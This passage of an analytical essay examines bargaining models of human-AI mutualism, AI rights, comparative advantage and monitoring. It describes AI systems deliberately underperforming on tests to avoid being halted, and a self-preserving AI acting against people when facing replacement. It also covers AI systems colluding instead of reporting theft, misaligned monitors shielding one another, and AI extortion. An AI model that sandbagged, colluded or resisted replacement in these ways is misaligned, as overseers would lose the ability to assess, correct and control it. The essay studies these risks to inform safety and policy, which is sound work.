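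These results come from equations that Chakraborty chose, not from data about people and AI. He acknowledges this and describes the simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency. A unit of recovery time doesn't correspond to any fixed length of real time, and the 40.5 per cent isn't the probability that AI will dominate people.

A deeper problem is that the main equation moves everything towards a higher shared score, which rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI's freedom to develop, and falls with conflict. Nobody in the model can gain by betraying a partner, whereas the possibility of such a gain is the whole difficulty in Salib and Goldstein's game. Chakraborty acknowledges that the model doesn't yet capture hidden information or deliberate misrepresentation. The model states precisely the idea that a partnership needs both benefit and restraint, but a government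 can't use it to decide how much restraint to apply.

### Many AI systems that check one another

Salib and Goldstein treat AI as a single player. Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and co-authors proposed in 2025 that people could be safer with many AI agents that differ from one another. They argue from computability theory that nobody can guarantee the complete alignment of a general-purpose AI system. Since they consider some misalignment unavoidable, they would keep a variety of agents with competing goals so that none could dominate. People could then side with the agents closest to their own interests.

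One study tested part of this idea by having people and AI agents try to change language models' opinions in conversation. Open models behaved in more varied ways than proprietary ones, whose safeguards seemed to limit the variety. The results are evidence that AI systems can differ and influence one another, but they are far from showing that these systems would restrain one another when money or power was at stake.

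The benefit of variety depends on whether the agents fail independently. Suppose five AI systems watch a company's accounts, and each misses one theft in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss only about one theft in 3,000. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, all five will miss one theft in five. Most current agents rely on the same few families of models, so products with different names may be much less varied than they seem.

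Agents that could check one another may also collude. For example, five systems that notice a theft could report it or share the proceeds. In the Hugging Face attack, agents started to cooperate even though their developer intended them to work alone. But those agents all came from one company, so the incident is a poor test of what very different systems would do.

Rival AI systems could also balance one another and leave people out. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved a balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland. A balance among AI systems might likewise hold at people's expense unless people had some leverage of their own, such as control over electricity or the power to decide which AI systems get work.

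### Is control over AI desirable?

If AI systems come to resemble persons, there may be moral as well as practical reasons to prefer a balance. Nyholm, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, since it is wrong to want complete control over another person. His claim is partly about what such control would symbolise, so it doesn't depend on proof that the robot is conscious. Control over an AI that works as an extension of oneself is different because it is closer to self-control, as when a surgeon controls the software that steadies her hand.

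Vacek replies that people should have limited but considerable control, which fits ordinary life better than a choice between complete control and none. A hospital can set a surgeon's duties, review her work and suspend her, although it doesn't own her and can't alter her mind. Few people think this wrongs her. Meaningful control over an AI system could be acceptable for the same reason.

However, the usual ways of correcting and stopping AI systems go further than anything a hospital is allowed to do. Retraining can change a system's goals, and permanent deletion ends it. If the system had the moral standing of a person, retraining it might resemble brainwashing, and deleting it might resemble killing. Pausing it and keeping a copy would be much easier to defend, and would often be enough to prevent immediate harm.

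Salib and Goldstein try to avoid this question by justifying AI rights entirely by their effect on human safety. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing, and scientists disagree about how consciousness arises, so requiring answers to these questions before passing a law might delay it for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein add that rights to trade and own property would also benefit any AI systems that have interests, by letting them choose what to pursue.

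But the two aims can conflict. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems privacy and the freedom to reproduce. They accept that denying people some of these rights would be wrong, but say that denying them to AI may not be, because AI may not value privacy for its own sake. If some AI systems did value it, they might have reasonable grounds to refuse the restrictions that kept people safe.

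## Would such a balance last once AI no longer needs people?

A delivery company settles with striking drivers because it can't move parcels without them. If its vans could drive themselves, the drivers could strike for years without getting a better offer. AI systems that could do everything people do might put all of humanity in the same position. Salib and Goldstein exclude such systems from their argument for trade, because the most capable ones "may simply not need anything from humans".

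In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) studies what happens to mutualism once AI no longer needs people. He concludes that mutualism may give people time to achieve alignment but can't replace it. Part of this conclusion follows from a mathematical model of bargaining, and part depends on assumptions about how AI will develop.

### A peaceful deal can leave people worse off

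Suppose a farmer earns £30,000 a year from land beside a river. A company then builds a dam upstream and could divert the water, which would cut his income to £10,000. It offers to let some water through in return for access to his land. He would then earn £15,000, so he signs. His income is half of what it was before the dam, although nobody has fought or broken a contract.

The £30,000 is the farmer's *no-interaction baseline*, which is how well off he would be if he and the company had never met. The £10,000 is his *disagreement point*, which is what he gets if they fail to agree. Bargaining guarantees him only the £10,000, but mutualism requires both sides to end up above their no-interaction baselines. Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war in their game, whereas Mohseni compares peace with the world before AI.

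### What trade can secure

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Four quantities matter most:

- *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. It was 1 before AI, and AI raises it, for example through better crops and medicines.
- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people's help. It runs from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (full independence).
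- γ is the cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- α is the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare rather than to its own goal. It runs from 0 to 1.

In his worked version, people with a share *x* of the resources have a welfare of 1 − *e*^(−*sx*). Before AI, they had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 4, a quarter of the resources gives them the same welfare, because 4 × ¼ = 1.

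Suppose also that sustaining human labour and institutions takes a fifth of the resources, and that the AI could produce 100 units of whatever it wants with all the resources and people's help. An AI with no alignment shares resources only if it produces more that way:

| Independence θ | AI's output with all the resources but no help | Largest share it would give people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
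| 0.5 | 50 | 50 per cent | Both sides can gain |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 per cent | Both sides can gain |
| 0.78 | 78 | 22 per cent | Trade is possible, but people are worse off than before AI |
| 0.9 | 90 | None | Paying a fifth would leave the AI only 80, so it doesn't trade |
| 1 | 100 | None | People have nothing to sell |

Trade alone can therefore keep both sides better off only while θ is below 0.75, however capable the AI is. An AI that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much with or without people, so it gains the same fraction from their help.

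Even below the limit, people may get a bad deal. Mohseni uses John Nash's standard bargaining solution, in which the two sides choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points, weighted by bargaining power. Suppose θ is 0.5 and people would lose half their earlier welfare if bargaining failed. With equal bargaining power, they get about 26 per cent of the resources and are slightly better off than before AI. If the AI has three quarters of the bargaining power, they get only the fifth of the resources that keeps them working, and their welfare falls to 0.55.

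Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Trade could have benefited both sides in 62 per cent of them, but it did so without any alignment in only 37 per cent, because in the rest the AI bargained people down too far. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities.

At θ = 1, people with nothing to sell must rely on γ. An AI with no alignment would leave them a quarter of the resources only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. If they could destroy 30 of its 100 units, it would have 70 left after a conflict, so it would accept a deal that gave people 28 per cent and left it 72. This would protect people, but it wouldn't be mutualism, since the AI would have 100 if people didn't exist. The AI would also have a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

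### Would people still have valuable work?

The economics writer Noah Smith gives a reason to think that θ might never reach 1. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), he supposes that a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 by seeing the same patient. Sending the patient to the human doctor still produces more value overall, because it frees the computing power for engineering. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. This reasoning holds however good AI becomes, as long as computing power is limited and AI always has something more valuable to do.

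In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that people add something to production, but not that they add enough to pay for what they need. If an AI system could use the resources that go into the doctor's food, housing and energy to produce $300 in the same hour, employing her would waste $100. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which are still kept for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

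Smith himself makes an exception for energy. He writes that if people could turn more energy into more computing power without limit, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because computing power also depends on chip factories, whose cost doubles about every four years. He also expects governments to intervene before people starve. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as an argument for some limit on data centres, so that AI never uses too much of the land and energy people need.

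A limit of that kind would protect people well if they could enforce it. Smith also assumes that people own the AI systems and receive the profits, and he worries that AI systems could own their own means of production. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend for AI would make his assumption less likely to hold.

### Would an AI that needs nothing leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett, who supports legal rights for AI, thinks that an AI that doesn't need people would have little reason to hurt them. In the discussion of his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), he argues that as people lose influence, it becomes easier to harm them but also "less important to do so". He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, so nobody has a reason to fight them.

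Mohseni agrees that if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything from people, the partnership would end but people would be as well off as before AI. However, this holds only if the AI doesn't want their resources. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers and ranchers, who usually had no quarrel with them beyond wanting the land.

Barnett considers a similar worry, that AI systems could harm people without meaning to, as people harm wild animals when they clear forests. He expects people to do better than animals because they can negotiate and organise, and may use technology to enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents, since each of them will be weaker than its successors. But they could protect outdated AI systems without protecting people.

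Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that negotiation with selfish AI systems could amount to extortion. Suppose an AI demands money for not releasing a virus. People would rather pay than face a pandemic, so both sides prefer the deal. But another AI could make a larger demand five minutes later. Like the farmer, people would be better off accepting each deal than refusing it, but worse off than if they had never met the other party.

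Barnett answered that even extortion wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this claim. In Mohseni's model, whether the claim holds depends on how the wealth is divided. If *s* is 4 and people get a tenth of the resources, their welfare is about half what it was before AI, however much the AI produces with the rest.

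Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are less hopeful than Barnett. They argue that agreements between people generally hold because neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but that peace may fail if one of them finds a reliable way to win. They also point out that a predator would harm itself by hunting its prey to extinction.

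Neither protection would apply to a superintelligent AI that could win a conflict and didn't need people. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest invasive species as a closer comparison, because developers design AI to do what people do. An invasive species can displace a native one without hostility, by competing for the same space and food. But developers have at least some influence over an AI system's goals, unlike an invasive species' appetites, which nobody chooses. Bengio and colleagues conclude that people should not build superintelligent agents without first making them safe by design.

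### How much would an AI have to care?

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, also doubts that people can keep a much more intelligent AI submissive. He thinks developers should make it care about people instead. According to Fortune (2025), he sees a mother and her baby as the only example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

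An AI that could rewrite itself might delete its own concern for people. Hinton said in October 2026 that developers should design such an AI not to want to do this, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). A mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

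Mohseni agrees that care could protect people who have no leverage, and calculates how much they would need. The AI in his model gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own output. Suppose it is fully independent, people can't impose any cost on it, and *s* is 4. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, people are better off than before only if

α > κ ÷ (κ + 1.47),

where κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources. The 1.47 is the rate at which human welfare rises with extra resources when people have a quarter of them. Mohseni also proves a lower minimum that applies however the two sides bargain:

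| Capability κ | Minimum α under any bargain | Minimum α if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The required alignment approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable. A more capable AI gives up more of its own output for every acre it leaves to people, so it has to care more about them to leave them the land. The exact numbers mean little, since they depend on the units for welfare and output.

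This result depends on what Mohseni calls the *premise of insatiable goals*. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it places on extra resources grows without limit relative to the value people place on them. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips would soon have little use for more land.

The premise would also be false if human productivity kept pace with AI. If *s* rose tenfold whenever κ did, an α just above 0.40 would always be enough. People would need only 2.5 per cent of the resources when κ was 10, and 0.025 per cent when it was 1,000. Mohseni doubts that their needs could keep shrinking, because there is a limit to how much technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person requires.

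Developers might also train an AI to care about the wrong thing. Suppose an AI has an α of 0.9, but only a tenth of the welfare measure it cares about reflects how people are doing, and the rest is fixed. It then bargains like an AI with an α of 0.47. As IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes, researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put people's safety first.

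In Hinton's comparison, the baby is cared for but not in control. It can get its mother's attention, but it can't choose where the family lives or replace her if she makes bad decisions. Mohseni also considers people who value the ability to correct the AI as well as their resources. Suppose correction makes up 30 per cent of what they value, and the AI fully achieves its goal, which has a maximum value of 1. If full oversight would lead to a correction 10 per cent of the time, the AI needs an α of at least 0.25 to accept it. If the figure is 60 per cent, it needs at least 0.67. The AI must therefore care more about people to accept more effective oversight, even if its goals are satiable.

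### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

An AI that still needed people could promise to treat them well after it stopped needing them. Suppose people and the AI each get 10 today, and the AI could produce 100 if it became more capable and independent. If it promised people 30 and kept 70, both would gain. But once it is independent, it could offer them only 4. If people expect that, they halt its development while they can, and both sides stay at 10.

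Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. James Fearon and Robert Powell have used it to explain some wars, in which a declining country attacks because its rising rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Mohseni proves that people would never halt development wastefully if the AI could bind itself to giving them a share later. But that commitment would have to hold even though the AI may be able to outthink whoever enforces it. People would also get better terms by negotiating while they could still halt the AI's development.

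Bengio and colleagues expect a deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI is able to take over. A deal may also fail if the AI's position is getting weaker. They note that an AI may act against people, even with poor odds of success, if it knows that its developer will soon replace it.

Partial alignment can make a halt more likely. In one of Mohseni's examples, people wastefully halted development in 65 per cent of possible futures when the AI had no alignment, and in 86 per cent when alignment (α) was 0.8. People had more to lose later because the moderately aligned AI gave them such a good deal at the start. The wasteful halts disappeared only when α passed about 0.995.

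People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests deliberately. Suppose it values continuing at 100, and testers catch 60 per cent of such deception. Hiding its ability is then worth 40 on average, so it gains by hiding unless the drawbacks of hiding exceed 40. An aligned AI that wanted to continue would have the same reason to hide, so the deception wouldn't show that an AI was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

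### When the least caring systems grow fastest

So far the AI has been a single party, but developers make many versions of their systems. Suppose an aligned version leaves people a quarter of its resources and a misaligned version leaves them nothing. If each version grows in proportion to what it keeps, the misaligned one gradually takes over.

Sanctions can prevent this. In the model, a sanction is any loss that a misaligned version suffers, such as when its developer retires it or customers leave. Suppose monitors catch 40 per cent of misaligned systems and take half the resources of each one they catch. Misaligned systems then lose 20 per cent of their resources on average, and they still grow faster than the aligned ones. If the monitors catch 60 per cent, the average loss rises to 30 per cent and the misaligned systems die out.

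Monitoring AI systems with others from the same population is riskier, because misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned systems. If the detection rate would be 60 per cent with only aligned monitors, misaligned systems die out as long as they make up less than about 17 per cent of the population. Above that share, the detection rate falls below 50 per cent and misaligned systems take over the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population.

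A few generous AI systems wouldn't be enough. In another version of the model, with no sanctions, the generous systems give resources away while an uncaring one reinvests its own. The uncaring system's share keeps growing, and people eventually end up no better off than before AI.

These results assume that systems spread by keeping resources. At present, developers decide which models to copy or retire. This is more like selective breeding than natural selection, and it gives people a powerful sanction if they can recognise misalignment and are willing to retire a profitable model because of it.

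### Does human leverage have to disappear?

Mohseni proves what happens once people have lost their leverage, but he only assumes that they will lose it as AI becomes more capable. He also assumes that failed bargaining will harm people more and that the AI's bargaining power will grow.

Capability and independence can grow at very different rates. An AI that could prove any theorem would still need people to mine copper and repair power lines if no robot could do so. To become independent, AI would need robots that could run the whole supply chain for chips and electricity. New kinds of work for people might also keep appearing, as they have in the past. Mohseni accepts this and recommends tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much of the labour, chips and power they need still depends on people.

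The assumption that γ falls as AI becomes more capable may not hold. If people can destroy only a fixed 30 units of output, γ falls from 30 per cent to 3 per cent when the AI's potential output rises from 100 to 1,000. But people could also limit its output by keeping resources out of its reach. If they could hold on to 30 per cent of the land and energy whatever the AI did, it would lose 30 per cent of its potential output at any level of capability. So γ falls only if a more capable AI also gets better at taking what people hold. That is plausible for a superintelligence, but it is a claim about security that the model doesn't establish.

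Laws could also penalize an AI for taking people's resources, but somebody has to enforce them. If people can't, they depend on other AI systems to enforce the laws, and on how much those systems care about people.

Where leverage does disappear, the biological evidence isn't encouraging. Mitochondria have lasted for more than a billion years because most cells with a nucleus need them. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job its mitochondria had done, and then lost them. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

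Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If an AI can buy the same labour from any of several groups, they undercut one another until none gets more than its disagreement point. A group that alone controls the supply of chips can hold out for much more. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI, without any alignment, until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment level, α, of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. With the elite's bargaining power and costs, the majority wouldn't need any alignment at a θ of 0.5 either.
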